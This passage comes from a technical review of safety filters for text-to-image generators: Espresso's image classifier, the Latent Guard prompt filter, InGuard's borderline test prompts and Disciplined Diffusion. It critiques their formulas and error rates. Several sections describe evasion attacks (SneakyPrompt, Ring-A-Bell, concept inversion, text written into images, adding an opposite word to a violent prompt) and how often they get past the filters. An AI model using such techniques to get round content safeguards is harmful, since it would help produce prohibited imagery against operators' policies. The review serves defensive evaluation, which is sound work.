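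A fairer comparison uses settings that change the images by similar amounts. For nudity, DUO's weakest setting with SLD and the recovered embedding made 93.7% of images safe at a similarity of 0.71. A stronger DUO setting without guidance reached 92.6% at 0.70, a difference of one image out of 95. Strengthening DUO alone could therefore achieve much of the gain for nudity, although no setting of DUO alone reached 98.9%. The case for guidance is stronger for violence, where DUO alone made at most 75.3% of images safe, at a similarity of only 0.63.

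The method takes little computation. Recovering an embedding took about 15 minutes per model on one graphics card, and an embedding from one DUO setting also worked on the other three. With SLD at the weakest setting, for example, the transferred embedding made 90.5% of nudity images safe, compared with 93.7% for the embedding recovered from the model itself. But the operator needs a collection of harmful images (77 for nudity and 150 for violence in this study), and Shin and colleagues tested only one removal method on one old generator.

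They also used a single embedding per concept and didn't rerun concept inversion on the combined defence. STEREO's repeated searches suggest that a generator may have several such embeddings, so steering away from one could leave others available. Someone with the weights could also switch the guidance off, so the method is more useful on a hosted service, where it can reduce the harm from prompts that get past the filter. A builder could also try adding the recovered embedding to a prompt filter's list of prohibited concepts. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would probably work only with the text encoder the embedding came from.

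## Comparing an image with the prohibited concept and its opposite

Stable Diffusion's image filter cannot count an image's similarity to a harmless opposite in the image's favour. Espresso, a filter that Das and colleagues first posted in 2024 and presented at the security conference CODASPY in 2025, can. It compares each finished image with two short texts, one for the prohibited concept and one for an acceptable concept such as its opposite, and blocks the image if it is closer to the prohibited concept.

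### The rule

Let *x* be the embedding of the image, *u* the embedding of the prohibited concept (say, "violence") and *a* the embedding of the acceptable one ("peaceful"). Espresso computes

*p* = exp(100 cos(*x*, *u*)) / [exp(100 cos(*x*, *u*)) + exp(100 cos(*x*, *a*))]

and blocks the image if *p* is above 0.5. This formula, a softmax, turns the two similarities into shares that add up to 1. The factor of 100 comes from dividing by CLIP's usual temperature of 1/100. If an image has a similarity of 0.26 to "violence" and 0.24 to "peaceful", the scaled scores are 26 and 24, and *p* is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Espresso blocks it.

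The two similarities affect *p* only through their gap of 0.02, so an image with similarities of 0.12 and 0.10 also gets 0.88. The factor of 100 doesn't affect the decision unless the operator moves the threshold from 0.5, because *p* exceeds 0.5 whenever the first similarity is larger. Blocking at 0.9, for instance, would require a gap of about 0.022.

The two-number encoder shows why the second comparison helps. Suppose the prohibited concept is "a violent crowd", at (4, 1), and the acceptable one is "a peaceful crowd", at (4, −1). Two pictures then score as follows:

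| Picture | Similarity to "a violent crowd" | Similarity to "a peaceful crowd" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A peaceful crowd (4, −1) | 0.88 | 1.00 | lets through |
| A knife fight in a kitchen (1, 1) | 0.86 | 0.51 | blocks |

Comparing the two columns classifies both pictures correctly, because the shared subject of the two texts raises both similarities equally and cancels out. Subtracting (4, −1) from (4, 1) leaves (0, 2), so the decision depends only on the number that records violence. In a real encoder, the subtraction leaves every difference between the two texts, which is mostly the intended contrast if the builder chose the texts well. The comparison also turns the task into choosing between two captions for one image, which CLIP handled better in Alshehri and colleagues' tests of negation.

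The rule has no option for "neither". A photo of a teapot has nothing to do with violence or peace, but Espresso still labels it as one or the other, and blocks it if its similarity to "violence" is higher by even 0.001. A developer could add a minimum similarity to the prohibited concept, below which the filter never blocks an image. That would keep the teapot from being blocked, but would bring back some of the weakness that the comparison with the opposite concept is meant to remove.

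### Why a second reference limits evasion

Das and colleagues argue that a filter with one reference lets an attacker change an image's embedding in any direction that lowers its similarity to the prohibited concept. With two references, the attacker has to move the embedding along the line from the prohibited concept to the acceptable one. For a pair of opposites, this line is the antonym path. An image that moves far enough along it should look more peaceful, which defeats the attacker's purpose.

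This slightly misdescribes the difference, since a single similarity also measures position along just one direction. A single similarity is a weak test because almost any unrelated content lowers it. Suppose a filter with one reference blocks images that score above 0.25 against "violence", and an attacker adds background detail that reduces every similarity by a tenth. The image above drops from 0.26 to 0.234, and the filter lets it through. Its similarity to "peaceful" also drops, from 0.24 to 0.216, so Espresso's *p* only falls from 0.88 to 0.86 and the image stays blocked. To get past Espresso, the attacker has to substantially narrow the gap between the two similarities.

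A filter that compares an image with both "violence" and "peaceful" is sometimes easy to fool. For example, the word "peaceful" written inside a picture can raise the image's similarity to "peaceful" without making the scene less violent. The filter's protection depends on how well the encoder's direction from "violence" to "peaceful" matches what people see in a picture.

### Choosing the acceptable concept

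The acceptable concept determines where the boundary lies, so Das and colleagues compared several candidates on separate validation images:

| Prohibited concept | Acceptable concept used | Candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | clean | clothed |
| Violence | peaceful | nonviolent, gentle |
| Disturbing | pleasing | calming, soothing |
| Hateful | loving | compassionate, kind |

They rejected "clothed" because it led the filter to block acceptable images with very little exposed skin. This happens because the filter blocks any image that is closer to the prohibited text than to the acceptable one. In an invented example, a photo of a swimmer has a similarity of 0.23 to "nudity", 0.22 to "clothed" and 0.24 to "clean". The filter blocks the photo if the acceptable concept is "clothed" (*p* = 0.73) but passes it if the concept is "clean" (*p* = 0.27).

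The best reference isn't necessarily an exact antonym, as "clean" isn't the dictionary opposite of "nudity". Das and colleagues suggest using a thesaurus to generate candidates automatically, which would save some work, but the builder would still need to test each word on borderline images. They don't give error rates for the rejected words, so it isn't clear how much the choice between "peaceful" and "gentle" matters. CLIP's trouble with negation may be part of why they rejected "nonviolent", though they don't mention this.

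Characters and celebrities have no opposites, so Espresso uses a broader category as the acceptable concept: "cat" for Grumpy Cat, "robot" for R2D2 and "woman" for Taylor Swift. The wording of the prohibited concept also affects how well the system handles harmless prompts. Das and colleagues measured how well its output matched such prompts, relative to a reference copy of CLIP, where 1 is ideal. The score was 0.98 for Grumpy Cat and Taylor Swift but only 0.37 for Nemo and Captain Marvel. Both of the low-scoring names are ambiguous (Nemo is also a submarine captain in Jules Verne). Das and colleagues conclude that specifying the prohibited concept more precisely can fix the problem without weakening the filter.

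### Training the encoder on the pair

Das and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to separate the two concepts. For each concept pair, they used 10 prompts with the prohibited concept and 10 with the acceptable one, most of them newly written by ChatGPT. They then used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate one image per prompt. Training took about nine minutes on one graphics card. Unsafe Diffusion, the trained classifier they compared it with, took about as long to train but needed 776 labelled images.

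For a character or celebrity and its broader category, training minimises

−|*u* − *a*|

where *u* and *a* are now the embeddings of whole prompts, each scaled to length 1. Minimising a negative distance pushes the two sets of prompts apart. (The printed formula scales the difference instead of the two embeddings, which must be a mistake, since the result would always have length 1 and training would have nothing to change.)

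This loss contains no pictures. Training can therefore lower it by moving the text "violence" away from "peaceful" and also away from pictures of violence, which would make the filter worse. Das and colleagues expected this to be a problem for opposites, so they use a second loss that includes the images:

*C*(safe images, safe prompts) + *C*(unsafe images, unsafe prompts) − *C*(unsafe images, safe prompts) − *C*(safe images, unsafe prompts) + *D*(unsafe prompts, safe prompts)

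Here *C* is the contrastive loss from CLIP's original training, which is low when each image is close to its own text, and *D* is the mean squared difference between the two sets of prompt embeddings. The first two terms keep violent images near violent prompts and peaceful images near peaceful ones. The next two push violent images away from peaceful prompts and peaceful images away from violent ones.

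The last term has a plus sign, so it pulls the violent and peaceful prompts together, whereas the first loss pushes them apart. The term may stop the texts from drifting too far, or the sign may be wrong. Both signs are worth testing when reimplementing the filter.

It also isn't obvious why pushing texts apart should do more damage to "violence" and "peaceful" than to "Grumpy Cat" and "cat". Das and colleagues say they chose the second loss because of initial results, and they leave the explanation to future work. A builder with a new concept should probably try both losses rather than choose one based on the concept's type.

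### Errors on ordinary prompts

The main comparison with Unsafe Diffusion uses Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate unsafe images from I2P prompts and harmless images from 200 COCO captions.

| Concept | False negatives, Unsafe Diffusion (%) | False negatives, Espresso (%) | False positives, Unsafe Diffusion (%) | False positives, Espresso (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Violence | 90 | 20 | 1 | 8 |
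| Disturbing | 89 | 53 | 1 | 1 |
| Hateful | 100 | 42 | 1 | 6 |

For nudity and disturbing content, Espresso missed far fewer images than Unsafe Diffusion at the same false positive rate, so the comparison is straightforward. For violence and hateful content, Espresso also blocked more harmless images. Unsafe Diffusion might have caught more with a lower threshold, so part of the difference may come from the threshold each filter used. Espresso may also have benefited from training on images from the same generator that produced the test images.

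If an operator blocks all four concepts, the combined false positive rate would be between 8% (if every wrongly blocked image also triggers the violence check) and 16% (if no image triggers two checks). For Unsafe Diffusion, the range is 1% to 4%. Das and colleagues suggest putting all the prohibited and acceptable concepts into one list and comparing an image with everything at once, but they haven't tested it. If the filter goes by the closest text, a single list could let through an image that a separate check would block. For example, a picture of a naked person asleep in a meadow might score 0.25 for "nudity", 0.22 for "clean" and 0.26 for "peaceful". The nudity pair alone would block it, but in a single list "peaceful" scores highest and the image passes. Running a separate check for each pair seems safer.

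The figures for violence are also hard to reconcile with each other. While choosing the weights for the training loss, Das and colleagues measured both error rates on validation images, including 100 drawn from COCO captions. With their final settings, the false positive rate for violence was 50% on the validation images but 8% on the test images, which also came from randomly chosen COCO captions. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of that size. The false negative rate on the validation images was 24%, so the two error rates added up to 0.74, compared with 0.09 for nudity. For a filter that ignored the image, the sum would be 1.

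Another measurement suggests the higher figure may be closer to the truth. The score for matching harmless prompts was 0.94 for nudity but only 0.59 for violence, while most of the retraining methods in the same comparison scored at least 0.75. When Espresso blocks an image, the user gets a replacement that doesn't match the prompt, which lowers the score. But if it blocked only 8% of images and left the others alone, the average could hardly fall below 0.92, even if every replacement scored zero. Blocking half of them could easily bring it down to 0.59. The score may also be low partly because the fine-tuned encoder matches ordinary pictures with their captions less well than before. Until someone repeats the test, builders should treat the false positive rate for violence as unknown, somewhere between 8% and 50%.

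The false negative rates depend on labels that may be wrong. Das and colleagues appear to count an image as violent because its prompt came from the violence section of I2P. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a 2026 benchmark, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that only 32% of the images generated from I2P prompts were risky. If that held for the violence prompts, only 32 of every 100 images would be violent, and a perfect filter would appear to miss the other 68. Espresso blocked 80 of every 100, so at least 48 of those would be harmless. The real share for violence may be higher, since the 32% covers all of I2P's categories, but Espresso's apparent advantage over Unsafe Diffusion could partly come from blocking harmless images. The nudity results are more reliable because Das and colleagues used only prompts that I2P's own data had linked to nude images.

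None of this measures the errors that a pair of opposites is supposed to prevent. COCO captions describe everyday scenes, and few resemble a peaceful protest or a boxing match. Das and colleagues acknowledge that Espresso may mistakenly block acceptable images near the boundary, and say they tested for typical use instead. Espresso should in principle do well on "a peaceful crowd" because one of its texts describes exactly that, but nobody seems to have published a test.

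### Errors under evasion

Das and colleagues gave their simulated attackers a full copy of both the generator and the filter. The table shows the share of unsafe images that Espresso missed:

| Input | Nudity (%) | Violence (%) | Disturbing (%) | Hateful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary I2P prompts | 14 | 20 | 53 | 42 |
| Acceptable word written in the picture | 15 | 26 | 39 | 37 |
| Optimised text (PEZ) | 16 | 25 | 14 | 20 |
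| Concept inversion | 0 | 38 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 6 | 8 | 6 | 25 |
| SneakyPrompt | 40 | 14 | 70 | 15 |

Espresso missed a smaller share of images than Unsafe Diffusion in 18 of the 20 combinations of evasion and concept, and the same share in the other two. Espresso did worst against SneakyPrompt, a method designed to get past filters, which succeeded 70% of the time for disturbing images and 40% of the time for nudity, nearly three times the miss rate for nudity on ordinary prompts. Concept inversion, which defeated most of the concept-removal methods in the same study, was a serious problem for Espresso only with violence.

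Oddly, 13 of the 20 evasion results are better for the defender than the top row. An attacker who wanted hateful images would have done better with ordinary I2P prompts than with any of the five evasions. One likely reason is that evasions built from clear examples of a concept tend to produce clear examples of it, which are easy to recognise, while many I2P images are borderline or harmless. This makes the evasion tests less demanding than they look. An attacker who aimed for images just on the acceptable side of the boundary might do much better, and Das and colleagues call designing such attacks an open problem. They propose training the filter on images that evade it, but haven't tried this.

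They also compared Espresso with the retraining methods on all eleven concepts shared with that work, and its scores there look even stronger. Under concept inversion, every prohibited concept scored at most 0.02 except violence, which scored 0.40. But this comparison favours Espresso, because the reference copy of CLIP that produces the score follows nearly the same rule as the filter. If both copies of CLIP mistake a violent picture for a peaceful one, the filter lets it through and the measurement counts it as a success. The false negative rates in the table don't have this flaw, although there are problems with their labels.

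### The certified bound

Das and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently small change to an image's embedding can't get a blocked image through. If *x* is the embedding, *p* its score and *t* the threshold, the filter still blocks the image after any change δ that satisfies

|δ| ≤ (1 − *s* / (*s* + 2(*p* − *t*))) |*x*|

where *s* is the number that multiplies the similarities, 100 in this case. Das and colleagues use the letter τ for this multiplier and also, elsewhere, for the temperature of 1/100. Anyone who puts 1/100 into the theorem will get a wildly optimistic answer. For an image with a *p* of 0.88 and a threshold of 0.5, the correct radius is 0.76% of the embedding's length. The wrong value gives 99%.

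The proof limits how fast *p* can change. Moving an embedding a small distance changes each cosine similarity by at most that distance divided by the embedding's length, and each scaled score by at most *s* times that. A change in either score changes the softmax output by at most a quarter as much, so the two scores together give a maximum rate of *s*/(2|*x*|). The formula also accounts for the embedding getting shorter as it moves, which makes the similarities more sensitive.

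With the threshold at 0.5, the largest possible value of *p* − *t* is 0.5, so the radius cannot exceed 1 − 100/101, or 0.99% of the embedding's length. Image embeddings in the study had an average length of 17, which gives a maximum radius of about 0.17. Das and colleagues report radii of up to about 0.15, or 0.9% of the length. The share of unsafe images that the filter both blocks and can guarantee fell by less than five percentage points at a radius of 0.07, and was still above half for every concept at 0.15.

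Acceptable and unacceptable images were at least 7 apart, nearly 50 times the guaranteed distance, and Das and colleagues conclude that the bound is loose. It is, but a builder can do better without a new proof. At a threshold of 0.5 the boundary is a flat surface, halfway between the two texts when both have length 1, and the exact distance to it is

|*x*| (cos(*x*, *u*) − cos(*x*, *a*)) / √(2 − 2 cos(*u*, *a*))

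If the two texts have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, the image with similarities of 0.26 and 0.24 is 0.02/0.63, or 3.2% of the embedding's length, from the boundary. That is about four times the certified radius, but only 0.54 for an embedding of length 17. The looseness of the proof therefore explains only part of the gap. The image is close to the boundary, so no proof could guarantee it against a change of 7. Das and colleagues found embeddings that might get past a version of Espresso without the fine-tuning after a change of just 0.028.

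The theorem assumes an attacker who can edit the embedding directly, which users of a hosted service can't do. Das and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which the attacker knows of a small disturbance that fools the filter but can only submit text. The generator didn't reproduce the disturbance, so the filter wasn't fooled. They call this a preliminary test and show one example from each group of concepts. The result is a reason to worry less about tiny disturbances, but not about prompts in general, because a new prompt can produce a different image whose embedding is far outside any certified radius. The theorem also covers only images that Espresso already blocks, so it doesn't help with the violent images the filter misses.

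### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Espresso. Zhang and colleagues tested other image filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 6,432 prompts that people had confirmed could produce the intended risky content. They generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as risky if an automatic detector flagged either one. A CLIP-based classifier reduced the share of risky prompts from 98% to 17% for explicit pornography, but only from 85% to 82% for weapons and conflict. Another image filter, Q16, reduced it only to 83% for pornography but to 37% for weapons and conflict. Espresso's results also vary widely by concept, so a good result for nudity is weak evidence that a filter will work for violence.

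The same collection could settle some of the doubts about Espresso, because it includes 20,792 images that people individually reviewed and found risky, and gives the reason for each. Running the filter on those images would give a false negative rate that doesn't depend on guessing an image's content from its prompt. Measuring false positives would require a separate set of harmless images, including some close to the boundary.

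Testing a newer generator would also be useful, since Das and colleagues used only Stable Diffusion v1.4. The rule needs only the finished image and two texts, so it can run on the output of any system, including one that doesn't expose its text encoder. Das and colleagues expect fine-tuning on a new generator's images to work equally well. The filter adds only about 0.01% to image generation time, so the main work in switching generators would be checking the error rates again.

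## Training a prompt filter on matched safe and unsafe prompts

Espresso classifies finished images, while a prompt filter works earlier, on text in which most of the words may be unrelated to a prohibited concept. Latent Guard (Liu et al., ECCV 2024) is a prompt filter trained on matched pairs, each made up of an unsafe prompt and a safe prompt on the same subject.

### How Latent Guard works

The training pairs come from CoPro, whose prompts Liu and colleagues generated with the language model Mixtral 8x7B. For the concept "murder", one pair is "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". The two prompts differ only in their last word, so a filter can't use the mention of a man to tell them apart.

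The image generator's text encoder, here CLIP's, then turns the concept and the prompt into vectors, roughly one per word. Latent Guard adds a small layer that uses cross-attention, which weights the words of one text by their relevance to another. For the concept "murder", the four words of "a man gets murdered" might get weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The layer adds up the word vectors in those proportions, so "murdered" dominates the result. The weights depend on the concept, so the same prompt gets a different embedding for each concept on the list. The real layer does this 16 times in parallel with different learned parameters and merges the results. It has 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in the text encoder, which stays unchanged.

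Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls each concept towards its unsafe prompt and pushes it away from other prompts. With one unsafe prompt *u* for a concept *c*, the standard form of this loss is

log(1 + the sum of exp[(cos(*c*, *n*) − cos(*c*, *u*)) / *T*] over every other prompt *n*)

where *T* is a temperature, as in CLIP's training. Liu and colleagues use batches of 64 concepts, each with one unsafe prompt and one safe twin. Each concept is therefore compared with 127 other prompts: its own safe twin, 63 unsafe prompts about other concepts, and the twins of those 63.

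As an invented example, suppose that *T* is 0.1 and that "murder" has a similarity of 0.8 to "a man gets murdered", 0.7 to its safe twin, "a man gets kissed", and 0.1 to each of the other 126 prompts. The twin adds exp(−1), or 0.37, to the sum, while the other 126 prompts together add 0.11. Most of the loss then comes from the twin, and the layer can reduce that part only by using whatever distinguishes "murdered" from "kissed".

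Once trained, the filter measures the distance between each listed concept and the prompt's embedding for that concept, and blocks the prompt if any distance is below the threshold. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond. Training takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

### What CoPro contains

CoPro covers 723 concepts (578 for training and 145 for testing only) and has 226,104 prompts. The filter trains only on prompts that name a concept and on their matched safe versions, so the versions with synonyms and adversarial text appear only in testing.

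An "unsafe" label in CoPro means that the prompt contains a listed concept, whether or not it would produce a harmful picture. When Liu and colleagues generated images from the unsafe test prompts, automatic detectors flagged only 23% of the images. The researchers warn that the detectors may do badly on generated images, so the true share could be higher. But their instructions to the language model include an example caption about a detective touching his gun, which many operators would allow. A builder who copies the method should check that the unsafe prompts break the operator's own policy.

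### Results with and without the safe twins

Latent Guard separates CoPro's safe and unsafe prompts far better than untrained similarity does. Liu and colleagues also retrained it without some of its components, and with fewer concepts. The table gives the AUC for the 578 training concepts:

| Version | Explicit | Synonyms | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Latent Guard | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
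| Without cross-attention | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.818 |
| Trained on 75 concepts | 0.864 | 0.845 | 0.854 |
| Without safe twins | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 |

The last row is the most useful result for someone building a filter. Without safe prompts in the loss, the filter still recognises a concept by name, but on synonyms it barely improves on the 0.587 that CLIP similarity gets without training. One likely reason is that the remaining comparisons are all with unsafe prompts about other concepts. The layer can then match "murder" with anything typical of murder scenes, such as a detective or a dark alley, and the matched safe prompt may contain the same details.

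Matched safe prompts also seem to matter more than a long list of training concepts. A filter trained with them on only 75 concepts scored 0.845 on synonyms, compared with 0.607 for one trained on 578 concepts without them. When the budget is limited, it is therefore better to write good safe matches for a few dozen concepts before extending the list. Cross-attention mainly helps against adversarial text.

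The experiment removed every safe prompt from the loss, so it doesn't show whether safe prompts need to be matched to unsafe ones. Ordinary harmless captions might also have restored some of the lost performance. The invented example above suggests that matched prompts should work better, because a random caption is already far from the concept and has little effect on training. But nobody seems to have tested this, and ordinary captions are easier to collect.

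Performance on the 145 concepts kept out of training was nearly as good, with AUCs of 0.944, 0.913 and 0.915. This supports the claim that an operator can add a concept without retraining. But for explicit prompts about these new concepts, a plain word list was more accurate than Latent Guard (0.895 compared with 0.867). Liu and colleagues recommend running a word list first and using Latent Guard to catch rephrasings.

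Removing a concept from the list may not work as well as adding one. When the filter checked only a tenth of the 578 training concepts, its accuracy on explicit prompts fell only from 0.868 to 0.810. If half the test prompts were safe, the filter must still have blocked at least 62% of the unsafe ones, even though roughly nine in ten unsafe prompts were about concepts no longer on the list. Some of those concepts probably had near-synonyms among the ones that remained. The filter may also have learned general differences between CoPro's unsafe and safe prompts. An operator who decides to allow a concept should therefore check that the filter lets prompts about it through.

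### The language-model baseline and outside data

Liu and colleagues compared the filter with a language model that they asked directly whether each prompt was unsafe. They also tested both on two collections from outside CoPro. One comes from the study behind the Unsafe Diffusion classifier, and the other combines I2P's unsafe prompts with COCO captions. The table shows accuracy:

| Method | Explicit | Synonyms | Adversarial | Unsafe Diffusion prompts | I2P and COCO |
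|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.794 | 0.701 |
| Language model | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.752 | 0.650 |
| Ordinary classifier trained on CoPro | – | – | – | 0.737 | 0.654 |

The language model did better than Latent Guard on adversarial text and worse on everything else. It took 0.383 seconds per prompt, hundreds of times longer than Latent Guard. It was a small open model with 7 billion parameters, trained not to refuse requests, so its results are a weak guide to how a current model would do. The comparison on CoPro also favours Latent Guard, because Latent Guard had trained on similar prompts and had the list of concepts, while the language model had neither.

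Latent Guard is weaker on the outside collections, with an AUC of 0.873 on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts and 0.749 on I2P and COCO, compared with 0.985 on CoPro's explicit prompts. The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately on each collection, which an operator with no labelled prompts from real users couldn't do.

The ordinary classifier used the same architecture and CoPro prompts as Latent Guard, but learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe instead of matching them with concepts. On I2P and COCO, untrained CLIP similarity had an accuracy of 0.526, the classifier 0.654 and Latent Guard 0.701, so most of the improvement came from training on the pairs and less from matching prompts to concepts. On the Unsafe Diffusion prompts, most of the improvement came from the matching, as the classifier scored only slightly higher than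 CLIP's 0.726.

Liu and colleagues also measured how many unsafe images reach the user, by generating images and replacing the output of blocked prompts with blanks. Automatic detectors flagged 2.9% of the images from the Unsafe Diffusion prompts with their filter, compared with 13.8% when the language model did the filtering and 47.1% with no filter. Because this measure does not penalize blocking safe prompts, a filter that blocked every prompt would score 0%.

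Liu and colleagues do not report the false positive rate, which was probably high. If half of each test set is safe, accuracy is the average of the share of safe prompts let through and the share of unsafe prompts blocked. An accuracy of 0.868 then means the filter blocked at most 26% of CoPro's safe prompts. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the accuracies and AUCs in the three tests are consistent with a false positive rate of about 25%. All three tests used the same threshold, and a threshold that let more safe prompts through would also have missed more synonyms and adversarial text.

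Independent tests found lower false-positive rates for Latent Guard, but these are still too high for most services because prohibited prompts are usually rare. In Li and colleagues' comparison on OVERT, Latent Guard flagged 14% to 16% of harmless prompts. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026), which proposes a competing filter, reports that it flagged 16% of everyday COCO captions.

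### Other encoders and evasions

Latent Guard has to be trained for a particular text encoder. Liu and colleagues tried it on OpenCLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and describe the results as comparable, which is fair for explicit prompts and synonyms, where accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. On adversarial prompts, accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.702. A builder who moves to a new generator should repeat the adversarial tests after retraining, even if results on other prompts look unchanged.

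The evidence on whether adversarial prompts evade Latent Guard is mixed. Its accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.87 when Liu and colleagues replaced CoPro's adversarial text with text from Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and P4D. But *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* reports that Latent Guard caught only 18% of SneakyPrompt prompts built from a different collection. CoPro's adversarial prompts may be easier to recognise because they replace only part of the original sentence, and the rest was written by the same language model as the training data.

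None of these methods targeted Latent Guard itself. Liu and colleagues have released its trained weights and warn that someone could use them to design evasions. They recommend that operators generate their own training prompts, which gives each operator a different filter. Evasions designed on the public version should then work less reliably, though they might still transfer.

### Choosing the twins

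CoPro has no separate score for opposites, so its results don't show whether Latent Guard would pass "a peaceful crowd" when "violence" is on the list. In the instruction printed in their supplement, Liu and colleagues told the language model to write each safe prompt as "a very positive statement" and allowed it to be the opposite of the original sentence. The main paper instead describes the safe prompt as the unsafe one with the concept removed and the rest left alone. For a prompt about strangulation marks around a person's neck, the published safe version has a necklace of flowers there.

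Some of the safe twins must therefore be opposites, but nobody has counted them. A more serious problem is that nearly all the safe twins are probably cheerful. If the safe prompts in training are all cheerful and most unsafe ones are grim, a filter can do well by detecting tone. It might then block "a widow at a funeral" and pass a prohibited scene described in happy words. The filter's good performance with a tenth of the concept list fits this explanation. But Liu and colleagues found that the concept closest to each unsafe prompt was the right one 93% of the time, so the layer has learned much more than tone.

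Safe prompts that nearly fall into a prohibited category are better matches for unsafe prompts than cheerful rewrites are. *InGuard* (2026), a safety system from Alibaba, comes with 10,000 test and training prompts. Some are harmless prompts written to be close to a prohibited category, where it says false positives are most likely. It notes that an earlier benchmark, Six-CD, made its harmless prompts by deleting the unwanted concept or using ordinary captions, and that neither kind targets these borderline cases. For copyrighted characters, InGuard's borderline prompts include other characters from the same series and lookalikes. For example, a filter that blocks Doraemon, a blue robot cat from a Japanese cartoon, should allow a prompt for his friend Nobita or for a round blue robot animal with no ears.

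The same approach should work for violence. For "a violent crowd fills the square", a builder could write several twins, each aimed at a different mistake:

| Twin | Mistake it should reduce |
|---|---|
| "a peaceful crowd fills the square" | treating an opposite as a synonym |
| "a crowd with no violent behaviour fills the square" | reacting to the word "violent" and missing "no" |
| "a crowd fills the square" | blocking any prompt about crowds |
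| "a grieving crowd fills the square" | treating a sad scene as a violent one |

Nobody seems to have compared these kinds of twin, so the right mixture has to be found by experiment. Opposites seem the obvious addition because they start out close to the prohibited concept and so have a large effect on the contrastive loss. There is good reason to expect some success, since the studies of single words found that a trained layer can recover part of the contrast between opposites. Negation may be harder, because cross-attention will probably give "violent" a high weight in the second twin, and the filter can pass the prompt only if the encoder's vector for that word also reflects the "no" before it.

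If an opposite term such as "peaceful" appears only in safe prompts, the filter may learn that the word makes any prompt acceptable, and users could get past the filter by adding the word to a violent request. The training data should therefore also include unsafe prompts that contain the opposite term, such as "an attack on a peaceful crowd", and unsafe prompts that contain "no" or "without".

A safe twin also has to produce safe images, which isn't guaranteed for negations because generators often draw what a prompt excludes. *InGuard* checked its prompts by generating an image from each one with five current open models and labeling the results with a vision-language model, which flagged no more than 3.2% of the images in any harmless category. Someone building a filter could run the same check with the generator it will protect and discard any twin that produces a prohibited image.

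### Comparing a prompt with two sets of examples

Latent Guard uses safe prompts during training, but the list it checks new prompts against contains only prohibited concepts. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) describes a system that stores the embeddings of many prompts labelled harmless or harmful and classifies a new prompt by its position relative to both sets.

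A small network converts CLIP's embedding of the prompt into a new embedding. It is trained to place harmful prompts close together and away from harmless ones, while CLIP stays unchanged. The system then finds the 11 harmful and 11 harmless examples nearest to the prompt, summarises the distance to each group as one number, and passes both numbers to a second small network, which produces a score between 0 and 1.

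The comparison resembles Espresso's, with sets of prompts in place of two fixed texts, so a shared subject again partly cancels out. Zhang and colleagues argue that a set is also harder to evade, because text designed to be less similar to one harmful concept is unlikely to resemble a whole range of harmless prompts. In one of their examples, a single suggestive word made an explicit concept the nearest neighbour of a harmless prompt. A filter using only that neighbour would have misjudged the prompt, but the score based on 11 neighbours let it through. Using 20 or more neighbours made the results worse, because the extra ones were barely related to the prompt.

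When the score indicates a harmful prompt, the system still generates the picture instead of refusing, then finds the regions that contribute most to the picture's similarity to the harmful examples and blurs them. This is meant to deprive attackers of a clear signal that a prompt was blocked, which they could use to improve their next attempt.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four collections of sexual prompts, including two versions of SneakyPrompt. They used a detector to count exposed body parts and reported how much each method reduced the count. SafeGen, the strongest competitor, modifies the generator to suppress nudity.

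| Method | SneakyPrompt, natural wording (%) | SneakyPrompt, made-up words (%) | I2P (%) | NSFW-56k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 72.9 |
| SafeGen | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.7 | 99.4 |
| Disciplined Diffusion | 99.5 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 99.7 |

On COCO captions, the match between prompts and images hardly changed (24.45, compared with 24.56 for the unprotected generator).

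Other figures in the paper don't fit these results. In the experiment that removes one component at a time, the full system reduces nudity by 92.8% on SneakyPrompt prompts, although the main results give 99.5% and 98.4%. The version that blocks every flagged prompt reduces it by only 74.5%. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that the system flags 98% to 99% of these prompts, and blocking that many should have removed nearly all the nudity. In the same test, Stable Diffusion's image filter still classified 18% to 24% of the outputs as harmful, which is a large gap even allowing for that filter's mistakes.

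The description of the method has similar problems. The printed rule counts a prompt as harmful when its score is below the threshold, so raising the threshold should flag more prompts, but in the results it flags fewer. The score in the experiments may have run in the opposite direction, which is worth checking before implementing the rule. Zhang and colleagues also say that the system's outputs aren't blurred and show people fully clothed, which blurring parts of a picture can't achieve.

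In the component experiment, where the figures should at least be comparable with each other, nudity fell by 92.8% with the network that reshapes CLIP's embeddings and by 83.2% without it. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that trained embeddings work better than CLIP's own. The paper reports no version that keeps the trained embeddings but drops the harmless set, so it doesn't show how much the harmless set contributes.

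Zhang and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts the system flags, and they didn't test opposites or any concept besides nudity. But opposites are easy to add, because extending either set only requires encoding the new prompts. If "a violent crowd" is in the harmful set, a builder can add "a peaceful crowd" to the harmless one and see whether similar prompts start to pass. The harmless set needs such examples because a prompt for a peaceful protest may otherwise be closer to the stored prompts about riots than to any of those about landscapes and portraits.

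## Modelling harmless prompts and rewriting the rest

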